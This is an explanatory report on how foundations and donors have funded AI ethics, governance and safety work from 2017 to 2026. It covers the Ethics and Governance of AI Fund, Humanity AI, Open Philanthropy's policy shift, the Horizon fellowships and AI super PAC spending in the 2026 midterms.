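In January 2017, Omidyar Network and its partners announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, the first large joint attempt to act on these ideas (Omidyar Network, 2017). Omidyar Network and Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. The donors wanted social scientists, philosophers, faith leaders, economists, lawyers and policymakers to shape AI alongside engineers and companies. Alberto Ibargüen, Knight's president, argued that "even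 algorithms have parents", who pass on their values.

The Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard anchored the fund. The Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* suggested that this university base would bring in voices that "industry-driven" efforts might miss. The fund planned no open call at first.

The fund began with the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, areas where software could already do serious harm by spreading false news, keeping someone in jail or causing a crash. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M* lists the first grants. The two anchor institutions received $5.9 million, and seven other organisations shared $1.7 million. Among the seven, AI Now in New York would study bias and health care, Access Now in Brussels would help put Europe's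 new data protection law into practice, and ITS Rio would examine AI's development in Latin America. Data & Society, also in New York, would study the human labour that AI systems hide. The fund also supported a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, now called FAccT.

The anchor institutions sat on the board that distributed the money, so the fund's main recipients helped to choose who received grants. This arrangement changed little over the years. According to *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022), the fund awarded about $23.3 million to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022. The two anchors received $14.5 million, and another $8.1 million went to groups that the director and the anchors found through their own networks. The fund's leaders thought of this approach as a "Silicon Valley mindset" of quick decisions.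 The fund awarded only $750,000, about 3 per cent, through an open call, which it held in 2019 for projects on AI and the news.

Universities together received 80 per cent of the fund's money and advocacy groups 5 per cent. The fund had brought in lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists, but most of its experts were still professors, and only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States. Karnofsky had worried about an echo chamber among his advisers on AI safety, and a fund that finds most of its grantees through its friends has the same problem, whatever its views on AI.

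The fund's founders expected it to grow as other donors joined, but it never did. The Media Lab's yearly grants stopped after 2018 and Berkman Klein's after 2019. In August 2021, with the money running out, the Miami Foundation, which administered the fund, hired the consultancy Caribou Digital to evaluate it. Several of the projects outlived the fund. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates powerful institutions' use of technology, used the fund's money to get started and had raised $25 million by the end of its grant.

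### Did "ethical AI" serve the companies?

Joichi Ito, who directed the Media Lab and was one of the fund's principals, resigned from MIT in 2019 after the public learned of his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That December, The Intercept published a broader criticism, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), by Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group. Ochigame argued that talk of ethics helped technology companies avoid laws that would restrict their products.

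A government can leave a technology to companies' voluntary principles, require inexpensive technical adjustments, or restrict and even ban its use. Companies generally accept the first two but fight bans. If facial recognition software makes more mistakes with darker faces, for example, a company can correct the errors and go on selling it to the police. But if the objection is that the police should not be able to identify everyone in a crowd, greater accuracy makes the problem worse. Ochigame thought that most well-funded research on "fair" AI addressed the kind of complaint that companies could fix.

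As evidence, Ochigame pointed to the fund's connections. Most of its money came from two technology investors, one of whom, Hoffman, sat on Microsoft's board. Its first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored the FAccT conference. These connections were public, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative* lists stronger relationships between industry, universities, civil society and government among the programme's aims. The connections show that companies had an opportunity to influence the research, but they don't show that companies did so.

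Ochigame's account of the Partnership on AI is stronger evidence. Five technology companies founded the Partnership in 2016, and the Media Lab was a member. In late 2018 the Partnership drafted a statement on a California bill that would abolish cash bail and make more use of risk scores like those of the invented court. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use such scores at all, but the draft set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly. The four researchers urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito complained privately to a billionaire investor that its members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed. The final statement did acknowledge that many experts opposed jailing anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

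The episode shows how a university that joins an industry body can lend its reputation to a position its own researchers reject. The account comes from one insider and concerns the Partnership, which was separate from the fund. Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment.

The best reply to the charge that the fund served only companies is what some of its grantees did. Berkman Klein and the Media Lab themselves urged Massachusetts legislators to look harder at the drawbacks of risk scores, and the legislators changed their bill in response. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used its grant to hire a policy lawyer, who helped it to win local bans on face surveillance. Etulain and colleagues count eight of these bans, and the ACLU counts seven. Ochigame wanted restrictive laws like these. But the advocacy groups that campaigned for them received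 a small part of the fund's money, so these examples don't settle whether most of it served companies.

Ochigame accepted that some of the research was useful, especially in the humanities and social sciences. Other critics have been less generous. *Economies of Virtue*, a scholarly volume from 2022, describes a wave of attacks that cast AI ethics as a new industrial agenda. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti calls such attacks "ethics bashing", but the volume treats much of the suspicion of companies' ethics boards and research grants as fair. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), Young, Katell and Krafft called for more open disagreement in place of what they saw as a manufactured consensus. The conference published this criticism itself, which is a modest point in its favour.

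Access Now, one of the fund's first grantees, left the Partnership in 2020, as Ochigame had earlier asked the Media Lab to do. It left because it had found no evidence that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes.

### The $200 million commitment of 2023

Ten foundations made a much larger commitment on 1 November 2023, alongside Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president. They were Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Open Society, Heising-Simons, Democracy Fund and Wallace Global Fund. They adopted five priorities that Harris had set out, which Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) lists:

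- protecting democracy and rights
- using AI to improve people's lives
- giving workers more power over how AI changes their jobs
- making AI systems and companies more transparent and accountable
- developing international rules

The donors of 2017 had emphasised bringing disciplines together, while the new coalition talked more about power. Its members were already funding research on monopoly and unequal power in the technology industry, and efforts to let workers guide how AI changes their working conditions.

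It is unclear how much of the money was new. Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, reported that the coalition would invest at least $200 million. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the foundations "have collectively committed" more than that sum. But the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* states that they were "already investing" it. At least part of the total therefore came from existing grants, and the main addition was a promise to coordinate later ones. Coordination is worth much less than $200 million in new funding, though it may help the foundations avoid paying for the same report twice.

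### Humanity AI

Six of the ten foundations (Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla and Omidyar Network) joined the next coalition, Humanity AI, in October 2025. The four new members were Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and the Siegel endowment. Doris Duke and Mellon are leading supporters of the arts and humanities, which were not a separate priority for the 2023 coalition.

Humanity AI promised $500 million over five years. Its launch announcement from the MacArthur Foundation sets out five areas:

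| Area | What Humanity AI wants |
|---|---|
| Democracy | New rules and partnerships that protect rights and freedoms |
| Education | AI that serves all students and widens access to knowledge |
| Humanities and culture | Protection of artists' work from theft, and stronger ownership |
| Labour and the economy | AI that improves people's work instead of replacing them |
| Security | High standards for AI products, from driverless cars to credit decisions |

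John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". In response, the coalition funds researchers, campaigners and technologists outside those companies.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reports that each member has to make its own grants in at least one of the five areas and also contributes to a pooled fund. Split evenly, the $500 million comes to $10 million a year for each foundation. Ford has an endowment of $16 billion. A foundation that already funded work on AI and labour might not have to change much to meet its commitment.

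Members' own grants can look quite traditional, with the money going to a university, as it usually did in 2017. In September 2026 Mellon gave Emory University $1.8 million for an interdisciplinary network in Atlanta under Professor Lauren Klein, according to Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026). The grant supports "human-centered" research, teaching and partnerships with local communities.

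The pooled fund made its first grants in May 2026. It announced more than $18 million, but $10 million of that was for a call that had not yet opened. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the grants that make up the other $8 million. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a project that will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. Data & Society leads it with the Digital Public Library of America. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names only nine of the ten organisations, so its list adds up to $7.5 million.

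The ten grants support different kinds of work towards the same goal. AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology and TechEquity work on law and policy. The Pulitzer Center trains journalists to report on AI, and Student Defense writes guidance for colleges, especially poorer ones. The Distributed AI Research Institute connects researchers with the communities they study, and Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. The Council on Foreign Relations, which received $500,000, is a well-established policy institute rather than an outsider.

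So did the Partnership on AI, the industry-founded body that Ochigame had wanted the Media Lab to leave. The Partnership now describes itself as a community of organisations from civil society, industry, universities and philanthropy, and Humanity AI values it as a place where they can meet. There is a reasonable case for this, because companies have information that nobody else has, and someone has to talk to them. But Humanity AI wants to loosen companies' hold on AI, so it should be able to say what the Partnership has persuaded them to do. Access Now judged the Partnership by the same test and thought it had failed.

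The September call moved furthest from the universities. Humanity AI invited US non-profits to apply by 21 October for a share of the $10 million, and particularly wanted applicants that had never seen themselves as having a role in AI. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) defines "community-led" work as work in which the people most affected set the goals, shape the approach and carry it out, "setting the agenda, not just informing it". A project that a university designs before holding a public meeting about it would not meet that definition.

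The call covers education, labour and culture. It will pay communities to build AI on their own terms, influence the rules or challenge AI that does not serve them. Beth Goldberg, Humanity AI's executive director, hopes the projects will show what a better future looks like, "with AI or without it". Projects that use AI models get priority if anyone can download and run those models, which makes the projects less dependent on the large companies. The definition of community-led work is clearer than anything the 2017 fund had, but it is based on who runs a project, not on whether the project does any good.

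### Europe, and money from OpenAI

The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations to help civil society groups influence how Europe develops and regulates AI. It also supports individuals through its Global Fellowship Programme on AI & Market Power. According to the fund's *FAQ*, the programme accepts applications from individuals and teams, but not from organisations. Fellows may have a host institution but do not need one. This suits the subject because part of Ochigame's criticism was that the institutions studying technology companies had taken those companies' money.

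The OpenAI Foundation uses much of the same language. When it launched its *People-First AI Fund* in September 2025, it promised "building with—not for—communities" and favoured projects that "enhance, rather than replace, human work". Humanity AI announced almost the same aim for labour a month later.

The OpenAI Foundation has also given more to community groups than Humanity AI's pooled fund has. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 organisations in December 2025 and then another $9.5 million, which completed its first $50 million. The second $50 million followed in October 2026. In the call for that round, *Committing to communities* (2026), the foundation asked for "community-led engagement with AI" that would make services and information easier to reach.

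The groups can spend the money as they like and do not have to use OpenAI's products or any other AI. Some of their plans are clearly useful. JustFix in New York is exploring tools to help tenants understand their rent records and deal with eviction. The OpenAI Foundation reports that the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, which uses AI for office work, helped schools triple the number of students receiving mental health services.

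The OpenAI Foundation asks applicants how AI could help a legal aid office or a local newspaper do its work, while Humanity AI also asks whether the people affected want the technology and who should control it. A tenants' group could use an unrestricted grant from the OpenAI Foundation to campaign against AI companies, but it has a reason not to if it hopes for another grant.

Older foundations also pay for AI tools. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others announced in July 2025 that they would spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI for public defenders, parole officers, social workers and others who help Americans in difficulty. Funding these tools spreads the benefits of AI more widely, but does not by itself give anyone more say over how companies build AI.

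### Are the goals too broad and the sums too small?

The 2017 fund wanted people to develop AI in a way that "vindicates social values of fairness, human autonomy, and justice". It is hard to imagine a result that would show the fund had failed. Etulain and colleagues had to reconstruct afterwards how the fund expected its grants to bring about change. They could not establish whether the fund had built the community it wanted, because nobody had defined that community and interviewees disagreed about whether it existed. Humanity AI's hope that people will have "a stake in the future" is no easier to test.

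Individual grants can have much firmer goals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that the 2017 fund supported, argued in a Pennsylvania case that defendants should be able to examine the DNA software that implicated them. The court ordered the company behind the software to show its code to the defence. The foundation also joined a long campaign for a New York law that makes the police publish their rules for each surveillance technology. Anyone can check whether the court made the order and whether the police have published the rules. It is harder to judge how much credit a grant deserves, but AI safety funders face the same problem, often without a verifiable result such as a court order.

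The money is also tiny compared with the industry's. If they spread their spending evenly, Humanity AI's members would spend $100 million a year, about one two-thousandth of what companies spent on AI data centres in 2024. Etulain and colleagues accept that donors will never match companies or large governments, but argue that universities and civil society can still inform the public and influence policy. This answer is right for funders who want rules, because a ban applies to a company however much it has spent on computers. In Massachusetts, paying one lawyer's salary had a large effect. The answer is weaker for funders who want communities to build their own AI, since good intentions don't make a capable model cheaper to train and run. Building on freely available models helps, but their developers have already made many of the important choices.

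### What about catastrophe?

In 2023, Michele Jawando of Omidyar Network spoke of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms". Humanity AI says less about extreme harms. Its examples of security are driverless cars and lending, and its open call leaves out both security and democracy. None of its first ten grants is specifically for preventing engineered pandemics or keeping control of advanced AI.

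Its members can reply that other donors already pay for that work, and that another $500,000 may do more for a group that helps badly treated workers. Some people in the field also fear that talk of catastrophe distracts from present injustices. The division of labour makes sense as long as somebody addresses the problems that concern both sides, such as governments using AI to watch their critics. That is a present injustice and also one of the routes to permanent dictatorship that safety funders fear.

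The two sides also need some of the same things, such as an independent inspector with a legal right to examine AI systems. The inspector could look for racial bias in one system and dangerous information about viruses in another. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has brought together more than 50 organisations in support of AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair". Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, from the safety side, and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. Such broad aims are easy to agree on, so the coalition will mean more if its members support the same laws.

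The public-interest argument is less useful for decisions about catastrophic risks than for those about courts or workplaces. An engineered pandemic could affect everyone, including people not yet born, so there is no particular community to put in charge. Nor can people judge the chance of a pandemic from experience, as warehouse workers can judge a scheduling program after using it for a month. Even a fully democratic decision about such a risk would have to rely on the specialist research that Humanity AI has mostly left to other funders.

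## When do funders turn to policy and politics?

Public-interest foundations wanted from the start to change the rules for AI and who writes them. Open Philanthropy took about nine years to reach a similar position. In 2016 it thought new rules would probably do harm, and in 2020 it often could not tell whether they would. In the meantime it funded research centres, training and advice, which could be useful whichever rules turned out to be right. By 2025 it was naming bills it considered valuable.

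### Why Open Philanthropy held back

In 2016, Karnofsky feared that regulation would slow down useful systems or drive research abroad, and he believed that press attention, some of it exaggerated, had already made premature rules a real danger. His remedy was more policy analysis, from institutions that could give the public credible advice on whether and when governments should intervene, even if that advice was "not yet" for the foreseeable future. He also hoped that policy experts would work through scenarios for transformative AI and look for signs that one of them was becoming more likely. They could start with the misuse of surveillance and drones.

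In Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its governance grants, Luke Muehlhauser asked whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Unlike Karnofsky's objection, this concern would not fade as AI became more dangerous, because greater danger would strengthen the case for regulation but also make it matter more who leads in the technology. Muehlhauser had no settled list of policies to promote.

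Open Philanthropy gave grants to GovAI, a research centre, to study how AI might develop and which policies would make a good outcome more likely. It was also the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that trained and advised officials. It funded the Wilson Center's AI seminars for congressional staff, civil servants and some members of Congress, as well as scholarships and career advice for people who wanted to work on AI policy.

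It did back a few policy goals, such as better ways to establish that an advanced system will work as intended. Better testing seems unlikely to backfire the way a strict law might.

However, research and training are not neutral, because whoever pays for a think tank has some influence over which questions it studies, and therefore which problems officials hear about. Open Philanthropy judged its governance grants by whether they would improve the outcome of transformative AI, even if the grantee was working on a more immediate issue and had no interest in transformative AI.

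### The Nunn-Lugar model

Muehlhauser took his inspiration from the end of the Cold War. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 tonnes of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, for which Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote a report on who would control the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, shortly before the report came out.

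Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. He and Lugar introduced a bill that year, which Carter helped draft, and the resulting programme spent hundreds of millions of dollars helping former Soviet states decommission their weapons. By 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

Muehlhauser used the programme only as an example of how governing a technology can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, and called AI a "very different" kind of technology. He also accepted that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything in AI governance that achieved as much.

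His own footnotes contain another reason for caution. Carter later recalled that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan when he briefed them, so the foundations may have improved or hastened a law that Congress would have passed anyway. The foundations also had a clear goal, because almost everyone in Washington wanted fewer unguarded warheads. Muehlhauser could not name an equivalent goal for AI. Nunn-Lugar shows how much a well-timed report can do when its authors know what to recommend, but it is little help to a funder who doesn't yet know which policies to recommend.

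### Support for particular laws

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was more confident. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that there were many policy levers governments "can and should use right now" to reduce catastrophic risks. They named two proposals that would require large AI developers to adopt certain safety and security practices: the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, and California's SB 53. California enacted SB 53 that September, requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

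Berger and Oehlsen listed these proposals as examples of valuable work, and said that Open Philanthropy had funded only some of the examples. Their list shows what the organisation supported, but not whether it paid for the campaign behind either bill. They also valued "if-then" policies, in which a company promises to put certain protections in place if a model develops a certain dangerous ability.

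Despite the support for SB 53, Berger and Oehlsen often found proposed rules on smaller harms too restrictive, and were typically sceptical of any rule that would not reduce the worst risks. A law against biased hiring software would probably not reduce those risks, but it is the sort of law that many of Humanity AI's grantees might campaign for.

SB 53 also suits a funder who shares Muehlhauser's worries. Writing and publishing a safety plan costs a large company very little, so the law is unlikely to drive AI development to a less careful country. But a law that requires so little may not reduce the risk much.

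They also insisted that the work stay bipartisan, arguing that everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe and that the structure of the US government makes support from both parties crucial. Bipartisanship is sensible if the aim is a law that survives a change of government, but it favours policies that both parties already find acceptable, which may not be the ones that would reduce the risk most.

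### Donors who want AI restricted

Jaan Tallinn wants to go much further, and his published priorities include restricting AI through data centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with veto power, and off-switches. He also supports constructive work, such as medical AI, AI that assists human intelligence, and controls built into hardware.

These measures differ greatly in strength. Labels let people know they are dealing with AI but do little to stop a company from building something dangerous. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but a weaker one if the worst possible damage far exceeds what the company could pay. A committee must be independent enough to block a dangerous project, and an off-switch is useful only if someone has the authority and nerve to use it.

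Tallinn's priorities are also an imperfect guide to where his money goes, because the evaluators in the S-process recommend most of the grants.

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it went further, publishing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. SB 53 lets companies build whatever they like as long as they explain their precautions, whereas a ban would stop them from building superintelligence. The disagreement is partly about delay. In 2016 Karnofsky counted slower progress as a drawback of regulation, while supporters of a pause see it as the main benefit.

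### Middle powers and journalism

Most of this effort has gone into influencing Washington. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures invited proposals on what other countries could do. The call, Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of between $100,000 and $2 million. Its "middle powers" include Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the European Union.

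Astralis expects the US or China to build the first AI systems that can automate AI research. But it thinks other countries have leverage because they supply parts of the chip industry. It also thinks they could test AI systems or act as neutral inspectors if the US and China reached an agreement. It points out that the EU passed the first binding rules aimed at the leading AI companies and that Britain's AI safety institute became a model for others. Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on research priorities.

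This approach partly answers Muehlhauser's worry that strict rules in one place would help laxer countries, because several countries acting together leave fewer places to go. But the leverage only works if governments are willing to use it, and a country that depends on the US for defence, for example, may hesitate to hold up American companies' supply of chips.

Other donors pay for journalism. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported in October that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit close to the AI safety movement, would spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on newsrooms and other reporting projects, both mainstream and independent. Humanity AI also funds training for reporters. Berger and Oehlsen say that good journalism helps society see where AI is heading.

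Journalism is attractive to funders with doubts about policy because they can support it without knowing which law would be best. But AI safety donors are now among the subjects that AI reporters cover. Even if a newsroom discloses its grants and keeps full control of what it publishes, a grant for AI coverage still affects how many reporters work on AI rather than other topics.

### What US law allows

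US law allows a public charity to do a limited amount of lobbying, which means trying to influence particular legislation. Under a formula that most charities can choose to use, a charity that spends $1 million a year can put up to $175,000 of it into lobbying, and no charity can put in more than $1 million. A private foundation must pay a heavy tax on any money it spends on lobbying, which in practice works as a ban. It may still publish balanced research and give general support to charities that lobby. Neither kind of organisation may support or oppose a candidate for office.

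Research, training and seminars for officials generally do not count as lobbying, so they are the easiest work for a charitable funder to support. They are also the work Open Philanthropy preferred when it was unsure about policy.

Donors who want to do more use other kinds of organisation. A social welfare organisation, often called a 501(c)(4) after a section of the tax code, can lobby without limit and spend some money on elections, but its donors get no tax deduction. A super PAC, a type of political action committee, can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as it does not give them money or coordinate with them. To promote a single law, a rich person can fund a think tank through a foundation and give personally to a lobbying group and a super PAC. Only the think tank funding would appear among the foundation's grants.

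### The dispute over funded fellows

The Technology Policy Fellowship was Open Philanthropy's most direct route into government. According to Open Philanthropy, the first class of 15 fellows began work on AI or biosecurity policy at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in summer 2022. Its grant record lists a total cost of about $2.9 million, including grants to some host organisations, or roughly $190,000 per fellow.

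Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, ran the programme, then turned it into a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He described how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, agree on a placement with a host, then work there full-time for one or two years. Horizon pays most of them $105,000 a year, far less than they could earn at a technology company.

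*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises an October 2023 Politico investigation of the fellowships. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was directing an inquiry into how Congress should regulate AI. His three main allies on the subject each had a fellow, funded by Open Philanthropy, working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for AI licensing, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. This was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies.

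Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. Lazzaro saw the programme as part of a quiet effort by Silicon Valley to influence the government from within.

The same month, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described a wider network. One new policy institute got its money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank to which Open Philanthropy had given $2.7 million for research on AI governance. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had just registered its first federal lobbyist. Some groups had other funders. The entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and anonymous donors from technology and finance had started the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute.

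Zwetsloot told the critics, in his interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, that Horizon took no policy positions and would refuse money from anyone who seemed to want a specific policy outcome, and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Some fellows did work unrelated to the dispute. One helped run the government's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Zwetsloot also argued that government cannot oversee AI companies without independent experts, and that former employees of those companies are sometimes among their sharpest critics.

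The fellowship was less neutral before Horizon became independent. The original Technology Policy Fellowship's organisers wrote that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity. They also asked applicants to explain how their plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals. Choosing people for what they consider important affects which problems they are likely to raise with a senator, though it is not the same as telling them how to vote on a bill. Horizon now says that it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment.

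The placements have since reached both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon says one fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay on in government. Their work matched a policy that many people in effective altruism favour, limiting sales of advanced chips to China.

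It is harder to show that a fellow changed a law. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The order of events is weak evidence of influence, because a senator who already cares about chips is also more likely to want a fellow who understands them.

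There is better evidence of influence from RAND, which Open Philanthropy has funded. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and the founder of CSET, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Matheny was directly involved, but as head of RAND he has good reason to stress its importance. "Informed" could also mean anything from supplying a useful fact to writing the first draft.

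Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the fellowships a conflict of interest and accuses the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress". The conflict is real in one respect, because Open Philanthropy has a strong interest in how the government regulates AI. By 2025 it openly favoured certain bills and disliked many rules on smaller harms, so the critics of 2023 were right about its priorities, though they did not show that its fellows had blocked any rule. The claim that the fellows are the industry's own people is less convincing. Some had worked for AI companies, and Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, but much of the industry soon began to spend heavily against the kind of law Open Philanthropy wanted.

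### The industry's political opposition

In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen noted that AI's growing economic importance had produced a new and "well-financed opposition" to many safety efforts. In the 2026 midterm elections, this opposition worked mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants a single federal law to override state rules such as SB 53. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) adds that the industry's super PACs aimed to punish legislators who promoted such rules.

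Leading the Future's supporters want to stop regulation, which they argue protects established companies and helps China. A similar argument about China made Muehlhauser hesitate in 2020, but he treated it as a reason to find out more.

The largest group on the other side was Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) therefore attributes the spending to divisions within the AI industry, an explanation that fits much of it. Super PACs cannot legally take money from a foundation's charitable funds, so it is a mistake to treat the contest as one between philanthropists and companies.

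The most expensive fight was over a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, was a candidate. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analyses the campaign records, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the results. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June, but said the spending had served "to elevate the issue of AI". The industry's groups then became more cautious. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

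Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from its opponents. The industry's lower total is surprising given the companies' wealth, but its opponents include populist groups as well as AI safety ones. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. If the $27.9 million leaves that money out, the industry may well have spent more than its opponents. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a figure of $250 million, which includes the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs.

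The AI industry did badly on election day. White found that its super PACs and those of the cryptocurrency industry backed winners in races that were never in doubt, but that most of their spending in competitive races supported losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans they supported lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. All 11 candidates targeted by two populist groups lost.

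It is hard to tell from these results whether the money worked. The Democrats won by wide margins across the country, so many of those Republicans would have lost anyway. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but someone can care about AI and still vote for their usual party. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

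The ballot measures are the clearest evidence of public feeling. Gage reports that 40 of 41 local votes on data centres went against the industry. But voters who oppose a data centre may be thinking of electricity bills or noise, and may have no opinion on engineered viruses or runaway AI.

Hashim expects strong AI legislation to be much more likely in the new Congress. The day after the election, he thought the Democrats might win 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Even then, they would be short of the 60 senators normally needed to force a vote on a bill, and far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. A federal AI law will therefore probably need Republican votes, as Berger and Oehlsen assumed.

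## What has made funders change their strategies?

Open Philanthropy's change of view on regulation is one of several reversals since 2012. New evidence about AI prompted some of them. Others followed a rise or fall in a donor's wealth, or another donor's arrival or collapse. These causes are easy to confuse because a funder that has just become richer also tends to see more projects as worth funding.

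### Karnofsky's change of mind

In May 2012, when Open Philanthropy was still a project inside GiveWell, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to define a goal that a vastly intelligent machine could safely pursue without limit. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the case for the machine's safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

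Holden Karnofsky thought an AI built as a "tool" would be safer than one built as an "agent". Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would choose the best action and carry it out. He argued that nearly all existing software worked as a tool, and that the Singularity Institute had just assumed very capable AI would not. He also doubted that the institute was well run, and he rejected the argument, which many of its supporters had made to him, that even an infinitesimal chance of its being right would justify a donation. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute and later made AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing.

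Four years later Karnofsky was committing more senior staff time to AI than to any other cause. He explained the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. An assumption about experts lay behind his technical objections. Hardly any had endorsed the institute's ideas, so he supposed that they had strong counter-arguments but had not bothered to publish them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met people working in AI who told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no concrete reason for dismissing it.

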